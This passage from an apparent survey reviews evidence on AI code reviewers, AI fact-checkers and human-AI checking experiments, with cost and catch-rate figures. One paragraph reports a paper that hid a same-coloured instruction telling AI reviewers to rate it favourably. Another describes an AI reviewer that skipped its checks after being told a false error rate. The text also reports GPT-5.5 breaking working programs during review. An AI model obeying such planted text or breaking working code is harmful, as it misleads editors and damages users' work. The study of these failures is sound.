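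Opus 5 does much better on CRBugBench. It wrote an average of 6.3 comments per change, and the known bug was among its top ten comments 77% of the time. That is about eight comments for each known bug it found, or 12 minutes of developer time at 1.5 minutes per comment. The real time may be longer, since its comments average nearly 190 words and a developer also has to look at the code.

Every change in the benchmark contains a known bug, which isn't true of ordinary pull requests. If only one in five pull requests had such a bug, and Opus 5 wrote as many comments on the others, a developer would read about 41 comments for each bug it found. At 1.5 minutes per comment, that would take about an hour, far less than the ten hours lost to an escaped defect in the cost model's example, although a person would have found some of the bugs without the AI.

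### Quiet and thorough settings

An AI reviewer that reports doubtful findings can catch more issues than one that comments only when it is fairly sure, but its precision tends to be lower. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which also presents its own tool, compared several tools on AACR-Bench. Codex caught only 5% of the issues, but its precision was 28%, or fewer than four comments per match. With two of the models tested, Claude Code caught 23–29% of the issues at 7–8% precision, or 12 to 14 comments per match. CodeReviewBench shows the same trade-off across 15 tools. CodeRabbit had the highest catch rate but ranked fourteenth for precision, while Graphite ranked second for precision and fourteenth for catch rate.

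Prompting an AI reviewer to be more thorough catches more bugs, but each extra bug takes more human time. With the default prompt on CRBugBench, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 2.8 comments per change and caught 60% of the bugs. At 1.5 minutes per comment, that is about 7 minutes of reading per bug caught. A prompt asking for comprehensive findings produced 4.7 comments per change and caught 67%, so each extra bug required reading about 27 more comments, which takes about 40 minutes.

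If only one change in five had a bug, catching each additional bug would take about 200 minutes. That is still worthwhile if a missed bug takes ten hours to deal with. But at five minutes per comment, each additional catch would take more than eleven hours, so the quiet setting would be better.

With the same prompt, Opus 5 wrote 60% more comments, but its top ten caught only about one percentage point more of the bugs. Developers can also save time by reading only the first few comments, since the first three contained 89% of the bugs found across the models.

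Security tools show how much the software around a model can change this balance. On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the catch rate by 8.3 points compared with the same model in ordinary Codex. This was mostly because it often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised the catch rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports.

An AI reviewer can use extra computation to reason longer instead of writing more comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on deciding whether to accept patches to the Django web framework. The models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high reasoning effort than at low effort. For Opus 5.5, medium effort worked as well as high effort and cost less. Extra reasoning of this kind may cost less than paying people to read extra comments.

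A higher catch rate doesn't always mean a smaller share of useful comments. In CR-Bench's original test, having GPT-5.2 criticise its own review raised the catch rate from 27% to 33% but lowered the share of useful comments from 84% to 66%. In the November update, self-criticism raised both figures.

### Which defects are left for people

AI reviewers are best at finding bugs visible in the changed lines. Yang, He and colleagues found that the odds of catching such a bug were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that required other files, knowledge of the project or a running program to detect. At that ratio, a reviewer that caught half of the less visible bugs would catch 72% of the visible ones.

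When the reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. The leading models opened the file containing the bug in 96% of reviews and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in 56%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8% of them. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both the pull request and a code comment. This is the shared-context problem described earlier, and using a model from another developer didn't solve it.

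Large changes are much harder to review. On CodeReviewBench, the catch rate fell from 60% for changes of up to 50 lines to 26% for changes of 1,000 lines or more, while precision fell only from 67% to 57%. A developer who judges a tool by the quality of its comments would therefore hardly notice how much more it misses on large changes, and might trust it too much.

AI reviewers caught severe bugs more often than milder ones on two benchmarks, but not on a third. On *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.2 with self-criticism caught 46% of high-severity bugs and 27% of medium ones, and severe bugs were also easier to catch on CRBugBench. On CodeReviewBench, the catch rate stayed between 35% and 38% at every severity level, from low to critical. Part of the difference may be because CodeReviewBench counts only issues that developers chose to fix.

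Nearly every model in SecPRBench found at least nine in ten of the easy security flaws. The best four models caught about half of the flaws that few other models found, while the rest caught at most one in five. A catch rate measured on common flaws would not show most of this difference.

People still do most of the checking for design and maintainability. On c-CRAB, the tools did best on robustness and functional correctness, did poorly on design and documentation, and passed only 8–27% of the maintainability tests. Problems in these weaker areas often depend on conventions that a project's maintainers know but have never written down. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and AI reviewers at catching severe bugs and reliability bugs.

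The defects left for people may therefore take longer to find than those the AI reviewer removes. In the cost model, doubling the time it takes to find the remaining defects cancelled almost all of the saving in checking time. Yang, He and colleagues would leave review entirely to AI only for narrow, low-stakes changes. A team can measure the size of a change before anyone reads it, but can't as easily tell whether a small change will break something in another file.

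## Tests of AI fact-checking on drafted text

An AI fact-checker has to find evidence and decide whether it supports what the draft says, because most prose can't be tested the way an AI code reviewer can test a program by running it. An error can get through at any of the five steps in the usual method: splitting the draft into claims, rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone, searching for evidence, judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and reporting to the editor.

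### One paragraph, five missed errors

Suppose an agent drafts this paragraph about an invented company:

> Harbour Foods had revenue of $412 million in the second quarter, up 9% on a year earlier. This was its fastest growth since 2021. Operating margin fell to 6% because the new stores are losing money.

Every claim in the text is wrong. The company's quarterly filing reports revenue of $402 million, up 6%, and growth was faster in 2023. Operating margin fell to 4% because of a legal settlement.

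When the checker splits the draft into claims, it may extract "operating margin fell to 6%" and leave out the explanation that follows, so nobody checks whether the stores are losing money. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in a system that checks research papers against the literature and, where it can, runs their code. They pooled the claims that the system and human reviewers had extracted from 36 papers. The system had found 88% of the pooled claims, and the average reviewer 68%.

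The growth figure makes no sense outside its sentence, so the checker has to rewrite it as a standalone claim. If it writes "Harbour Foods' revenue rose 9%" and drops the quarter, the claim will match the filing's 9% figure for the first half of the year. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having the checker read the whole report for context and judge full sentences instead of fragments.

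A search for the revenue figure may return an early news story that gives it as $412 million. If the agent took its figure from the same story, the checker will find that the two match.

The filing also gives an adjusted margin of 6%, which leaves out the settlement. A careless judge will accept the claim because "margin" and "6%" both appear in the filing. More detailed verdicts can help. The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, require separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. A source that backs only part of a claim counts as partial support, and a page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

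Finally, the checker may find that growth was faster in 2023 but bury the warning among thirty trivial ones. To avoid this, FactReview lists demonstrated errors first, then doubts, then claims it couldn't verify, each with a link to the evidence.

### Checking against a source

A model that checks a draft from memory may have learned the same errors as the model that wrote it. If the reviewer is given the filing, it can catch a discrepancy between $402 million and $412 million just by comparing the draft with the filing, even if it learned the wrong figure.

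Yue and colleagues tested several systems on 300 papers whose claims annotators had labelled, and counted how often each system marked a flawed or questionable claim as supported. GPT-5.5 did so 29.6% of the time when it assessed a paper in a single pass. FactReview, which uses the same model but gathers evidence first, did so 6.8% of the time. Both accepted about 77% of the sound claims, so FactReview wasn't simply stricter. Part of the difference comes from the fixed rules FactReview uses to assign its final verdicts. When the researchers let the model apply those rules itself, it marked 12.4% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported.

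Checking against a source does not catch an error if the agent and the checker both read the same wrong page, as with the revenue figure. The source may also be out of date. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a claim from SciFact, an older benchmark, that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study used to label the claim supports it, but newer research with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

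A claim can also cite a sound study and draw a false conclusion from it. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant does raise the risk. The people who labelled the claim had the study in front of them and still accepted the overgeneralization.

Checking claim by claim can't reveal most omissions. If the paragraph about Harbour Foods gave the right margin but left out the legal settlement, every claim would pass and the reader would still be misled. To catch the omission, the checker has to start from the source and ask what the draft should have mentioned. FactReview does some of this by searching for relevant papers that are missing from the draft.

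The draft may contain instructions for the AI checking it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a figure in a biomechanics paper contained a hidden instruction for any AI model to review the paper favourably. The instruction was a tiny line of text in the same colour as the graph. The publisher has retracted the paper.

### From SAFE to newer fact-checkers

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) were early versions of this pipeline. FActScore compared small factual claims with a fixed collection of documents. SAFE searched Google for each claim, repeatedly if necessary, and judged it from the snippets in the search results. Both were built when AI answers were shorter and simpler than the reports agents now write.

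Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran SAFE and several newer checkers on 621 sentences from 15 AI-written research reports, in fields such as public health and control theory. Experts had judged each sentence, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. The catch rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Model | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Cost per sentence |
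|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 25% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | GPT-4.1 | 60% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 75% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | Not given |

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, caught about as many errors as SAFE but raised far fewer false alarms. SAFE tended to reject a sentence whenever its search found no matching snippet, even though the support for a sentence in a research report is often spread across a whole document. DeepFact-Eval reads the documents and generates follow-up questions about them. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team adapted for checking, accepted sources as support when they were merely on the same topic.

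Fewer false alarms save a lot of human time. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the sentences were unsupported. In a hundred sentences with that error rate, SAFE would flag about 22 of the 27 unsupported ones and 43 of the 73 supported ones. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would flag the same number of unsupported sentences but only six supported ones. At five minutes per flag, an editor would need nearly five and a half hours for SAFE's flags and about two hours and twenty minutes for DeepFact-Eval's. An ordinary report probably has a lower error rate, because the researchers deliberately sampled important and risky sentences.

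Checking ten sentences together cut the cost by more than four-fifths and lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues describe this loss of quality as small, but nearly all of the extra mistakes were unsupported sentences that the checker accepted.

Working alone, PhD students checking reports in their own specialties correctly judged only 60.8% of 143 test sentences with known answers. They misjudged 56, and only 23 of the 143 were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of comparing their verdicts with those of increasingly capable AI checkers.

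The published breakdown of the first round also gives a rare measure of how much human and AI errors overlap. The experts were initially wrong on 56 of the 143 sentences, and the AI checker was wrong on 39. Both were wrong on 16, close to the roughly 15 expected if their errors were independent. This is far less overlap than between most pairs of models, though the result comes from one older checker and mostly planted errors. The experts corrected none of those 16 sentences in that round, because neither verdict was right.

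The three rounds that produced this gain in accuracy added about 50% to the time the experts had spent on their original checking. In the first round they spent a little over half as long per sentence as they had originally, but they already knew the material, so the experiment can't show how long they would have taken if they had started from the AI verdicts. The potential saving is large, because a hard claim could take an expert hours, while DeepFact-Eval's $1.16 would pay for just over two minutes of an expert's time at the average rate of about $30 an hour.

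Some apparent false alarms may be correct. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, found only moderate agreement among experts about which claims were true. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one draft said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

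### Do the citations support the text?

Checking a citation is narrower than checking whether a claim is true. The simplest part is checking whether the cited work exists, which takes only a database lookup. Even so, about one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to an analysis that Retraction Watch reports.

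Citations to real sources often fail to support the text. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) cites a study of medical answers, SourceCheckup, in which 50–90% of citations did not fully support the answer's claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations in reports by 14 models. For the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. An editor who only checks that a link opens a page on the right topic would therefore miss many errors.

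Those last figures came from AI judges, which can be too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on one long report with 624 citations. They altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing "infinite sum" to "finite sum" in a definition of the Taylor series. Six AI models labelled the citations, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements.

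The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. They also rejected 18–47% of the citations that did support their claims. The table shows the judges at the two ends of that range, with catch rates calculated from the published scores. The last column applies their rates to a more typical report, in which 20 of 100 citations are bad.

| Judge | Bad citations caught | Sound citations rejected | Flags per 100 citations |
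|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86% | 18% | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 47% | 57 |

The stricter judge would catch about two more bad citations and raise 25 more flags in total. At five minutes per flag, each extra catch would take an editor nearly an hour. That is a good use of time for a court filing, but perhaps not for an internal briefing.

The most expensive of the eight AI judges cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between their scores on factual support were small enough to be due to chance. The test covered a single report with an unusually high share of bad citations, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

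### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

An AI reviewer with access to reliable sources still has to decide how much to look up. Lijo tested this with short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly filings made after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised them. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or another company's figure.

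The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5. It could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes spent and an escaped error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. It rarely checked only some of the lines, although partial checks were useful. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

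Lijo then took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, the reviewer made lookups in every review and no wrong figures got through. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of lost time later. Lijo's model of over-trust predicts this pattern.

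The reviewer missed errors because it didn't open the lines that exposed them, not because it misread the accounts. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened such a line. All 16 missed errors across the three versions of this test came from reviews where it opened none.

A warning didn't help much. In another version, Lijo gave the reviewer the same 3% figure but told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. A wrong figure got through in 17.5% of the briefs. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning against it did not. An organisation could leave the drafter's record out of the instructions, or it could require all nine lookups.

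Lijo also tested whether review was worth paying for when the drafts had no planted errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs, and Sonnet checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no errors in 140 briefs overall, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the stated prices, that is low enough to skip the review.

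The experiment tests one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, and provides no direct evidence about people. A person might be more suspicious than the model of a 3% error rate, or might skip checks even when told the rate is 30%.

### Products that review another model's draft

Microsoft's Critique feature, which pairs GPT with Claude, is the clearest commercial example of one company's model reviewing another's draft. Microsoft says it is available only to customers in an early-access programme. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) reported that Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research tool running Claude Opus 4.6 on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That was a 13.88% improvement over the best system in the original DRACO paper.

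The score comes from Microsoft's own testing, while the rivals' scores come from that earlier paper. The comparison is between whole products, so it can't show how much the second model contributed. A fairer test would compare GPT's reports alone, after Claude's review, and after a second pass by GPT. *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the largest improvement was in breadth and depth of analysis. A broader report may be more useful, but it also gives the user more claims to check.

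A related feature, Council, gives the user two full reports from different models. According to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher*, a cover letter summarises where the reports agree and disagree. The disagreements could point a person to doubtful claims. The agreements are weaker evidence, because the two models may make the same errors or rely on the same sources.

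### Whether people spend less time

Yue and colleagues measured how much time AI fact-checking saves human reviewers. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers. Three students reviewed each paper: one alone, one with a report from the coding agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview. The review times include reading the AI report and checking its evidence.

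| Help | Minutes per paper | Known issues found |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 |
| Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 |
| FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 |

With FactReview, the students found two-thirds more issues in about a quarter of the time. The system cost an average of $3.20 per paper in model use and saved a reviewer about 71 minutes. This is strong evidence that a report with linked evidence can make checking faster.

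The quality gain is less certain than the time saving. The annotators who compiled the list of known issues started from claims that FactReview had extracted, although they removed invalid ones and added others. The measure also counts only known issues, so copying a false alarm from FactReview's report would not lower a student's score. The reports probably contained some false alarms, because when students checked FactReview findings that were missing from their own reports, they rejected about 15% of its judgements. In the main test, FactReview also failed to identify about a quarter of the flawed or questionable claims.

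Newsrooms have published little about how much time AI fact-checking saves them. OpenAI reports in *How news organizations are using AI* that the German newspaper WELT has added AI fact-checking to its editing system as an extra check. Fact-checkers at other organisations remain responsible for the final check. The European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking*, a study of interviews and the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations, reports that these organisations consistently describe AI as a supporting tool.

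Der Spiegel hoped its prototype would shorten the first stage of checking, but the Online News Association gives no measurements of this. The magazine publishes more articles each day than its fact-checkers can cover, and it wants the tool to help them check more. If it does, fewer articles may go out unchecked while the fact-checkers work as many hours as before.

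## Experiments with people who check work with AI help

With a FactReview report, the students in Yue and colleagues' test reviewed papers in about a quarter of the usual time and found more issues. Other experiments have found smaller time savings or none, and in several, people accepted more wrong work when they had AI help. These experiments compare people who have AI help with people who have none or a different kind. The researchers know which items contain errors, so they can measure both wrong acceptances and time, but many report only one.

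### Early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), AI help made people more thorough but no faster. Labellers at OpenAI looked for flaws in short summaries of long passages, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from a model. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including some with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. The labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without. They took slightly longer with help because they wrote more criticisms.

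Some of those extra criticisms were wrong. The summary's writer judged about the same share of criticisms valid whether people had AI help (71%) or not (73%), but people with help made more criticisms. The published averages imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and someone would have to deal with each of them.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse: ChatGPT's explanations saved people a lot of time compared with reading Wikipedia passages, but didn't make them more accurate. In the study, 80 crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were true. Crowdworkers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages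 were right 73% of the time and took 2.53 minutes per claim. Those who instead saw a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) then trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise short programs written by ChatGPT, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Some programs contained bugs that contractors had inserted, and others contained bugs that ChatGPT had made. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They missed fewer serious problems when the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. The paper gives no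 separate time for reviews done with CriticGPT, so it doesn't show whether the critic saved time.

CriticGPT's help didn't extend to harder problems. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Criticisms from an early version of CriticGPT made no significant difference.

### Faster, more accurate or both

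Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, timed 29 developers as they reviewed small Java or Python programs of up to 528 lines. The researchers took most of the programs from public sources and planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs. Developers worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that identified every planted issue, which the researchers had prepared but described as automatic. The researchers compared 24 of the developers' reviews from each of the three conditions.

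Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues both alone and with GPT-4's review, and 100% with the perfect review. Neither review saved a significant amount of time. Developers still had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code, and those with the perfect review could not know that it was complete. In the cost model, a perfect reviewer would reduce later losses but leave the hours spent on review unchanged.

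People did check short answers faster when they had help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check details that a small OpenAI model had extracted from three articles about wildlife. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. The researchers had produced the wrong answers by asking the same model for plausible mistakes. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI explanation of the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

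| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted differed widely. People with the AI explanation accepted more than half of them. Compared with people who read the full article, they spent about 20 seconds less per answer and let through ten more wrong answers per hundred. By Lijo's break-even formula, the explanation saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 3.4 minutes to deal with later. The explanation also prevented about five needless rejections per hundred. If each would have taken five minutes to sort out, the break-even time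 rises to about six minutes, which is still very low for an error in a medical or legal dataset.

With the three paragraphs, checkers spent 13 seconds less per answer than with the full article and accepted about two fewer wrong answers per hundred. But they also needlessly rejected nearly five more answers per hundred, probably because some of the supporting text was missing. If each of those rejections took five minutes to handle, they would use up all the time saved. A real checker could open the article in doubtful cases, which the experiment didn't allow.

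Few studies time people in this way, and several of those on code review rely on developers' opinions instead. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that four of nine developers agreed that a tool had saved them time. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared AI reviews shown at the start with AI help on request. Developers generally preferred the reviews shown at the start, but this doesn't show that those reviews saved time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites studies of how AI affects programmers' productivity but none of how it affects code reviewers, although Tufano and colleagues had published theirs the year before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled studies of fatigue and over-reliance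 among people who review AI-written pull requests.

None of the experiments described here timed people as they reviewed a large change by a coding agent. The best timed evidence on code comes from small programs and a model now several generations old. This gap is serious because an AI reviewer lowers checking time only if people check less in response, and by the right amount.

### Where the AI reviewer is silent

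Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that people search less carefully where an AI reviewer flags nothing. GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended with about 50%, so they found only around one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. Developers working alone found half of all the issues. The missed issues may have been harder to find, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. One of them was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

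GPT-4's review also changed where developers looked for problems, judging by their comments. Across their 24 reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, while those with GPT-4's review commented on 371 and tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. Developers with the AI review reported more issues, 11.8 per review instead of 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They spent about as long as developers working alone.

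This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. A favourable report can have the same effect as silence. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who read AI explanations rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read the full article. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their articles or paragraphs. Reading an apparent confirmation seems to have raised their opinion of the original work.

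The AI's confirmation was weak evidence that an answer was right. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the explanations came from the same model that had extracted the answers, which they had instructed to justify them. The model still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. This design probably exaggerates the harm a reviewer would do if told to look for faults, but it resembles an office where staff believe they have an independent check when the same model is reviewing its own work. The explanations did the most harm on lists and summaries, which take more work to check, and made little difference on short facts such as a study's location.

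### Where the AI reviewer is wrong

People seldom notice when a confident verdict is wrong. In a study by Si and colleagues, crowdworkers spent about as long on claims with a wrong explanation as on claims with a right one. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who overruled a wrong verdict most often did so because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave facts that supported it.

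A false alarm can also cause damage if someone acts on it. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the folder check was insecure. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, when users might need to write to them. A developer who followed that second comment would add write access that nobody had asked for, which could let other code overwrite files.

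McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people, but none of the experiments in this section measured how often they lead to harmful changes. There is reason to expect that they sometimes do. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and in the test by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs when it reviewed them.

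Relying on an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily lower people's average accuracy, even when they repeat some of its mistakes. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers were right 87% of the time when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. With only passages, the figures for the same two groups of claims were 79% and 54%. At those rates, explanations give better average accuracy than passages whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, and ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. But if the AI were right 95% of the time and people kept the same habits, they would be right only 84% of the time, because they would still reject 13% of its correct verdicts, and an organisation would get more accurate answers by using the AI alone.

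### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

In most of these experiments, people with AI help did no better than the AI alone, or only a little better. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers reached 74% accuracy with explanations that were 78% accurate. Contractors with CriticGPT's comments covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT did alone, but the contractors also removed some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints, which would save time for the review's recipient. Tufano and colleagues' developers added about eight percentage points to GPT-4's catch rate, but they could have done as well without GPT-4.

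People add more when they check only the items the AI is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of them, and crowdworkers without AI help on 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of several people 71.3%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

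Checking the 280 uncertain sentences would take people roughly 100 hours, because each sentence needed five or six judgements and people with the evidence made about 15 an hour. That is about 90 minutes for each of the 69 or so extra correct verdicts. Having one unaided person check every sentence would take less time, about 76 hours at the pace the researchers recorded, but would be only 75.1% accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain on new work may be smaller.

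The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public. The tasks ranged from science questions to spotting deception, and people answered questions instead of checking finished work. Combining people and the AI gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

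Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the AI was least confident. The AI alone scored 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it had got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. Specialists might do better, since they would have more knowledge of their own to check the AI's answer against.

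### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten arrangements, with an average of 72 people in each, on sentences where the AI was unsure. The table shows how often people correctly judged the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. The 45% figure is calculated from the other published results.

| Shown to the person | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
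| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

Of the kinds of help tested, only search results with selected quotes made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference, so the selection of quotes seems to have mattered. People who see the quotes benefit from the AI's search but still have to reach their own conclusion. In the cost model, this counts as help that makes defects easier to find.

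The extra time this takes depends on how much there is to read. Irons and colleagues' participants needed about eight seconds more per answer with three paragraphs than with an AI explanation, and were still faster than people with the full article. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers needed a minute and a half more per claim, with ten passages averaging 188 words each to read. People given both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took the longest, at 2.7 minutes. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone, so the passages didn't fully protect them from ChatGPT's errors.

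The benefit of showing evidence may also wear off. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes no longer helped, and showing reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than with no help. A company that tests an AI reviewer on new staff could get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

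Another approach is to show people arguments for both sides. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the explanation had been right. In Jain and colleagues' version, people got twice as much text as with the next longest kind of help, and were no more accurate than with no help.

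### Error rates, warnings and bonuses

Telling people how often the AI is wrong may not be enough to stop them over-trusting it, although Lijo's AI reviewer did check properly once it had the true error rate. Jain and colleagues came close to testing this with people. They showed them the AI's confidence in each verdict, which matched its real accuracy fairly well, and explained that the percentage was roughly the chance that the AI was right. On the sentences where the AI was least certain, it was only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, yet people who saw its verdict and confidence still did worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

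Every version of the help also carried warnings that it could be misleading. Some people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus made unaided people more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes. People made about 14 judgements an hour across all ten arrangements, which doesn't show how much time each kind of help took.

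A confidence score for one verdict doesn't measure the share of defects that a whole review catches. An engineer who knows that an AI reviewer misses 40% of an agent's defects has a reason to keep searching, but the figure doesn't show where to look. None of these experiments gave people the reviewer's catch rate and then measured how long they searched.

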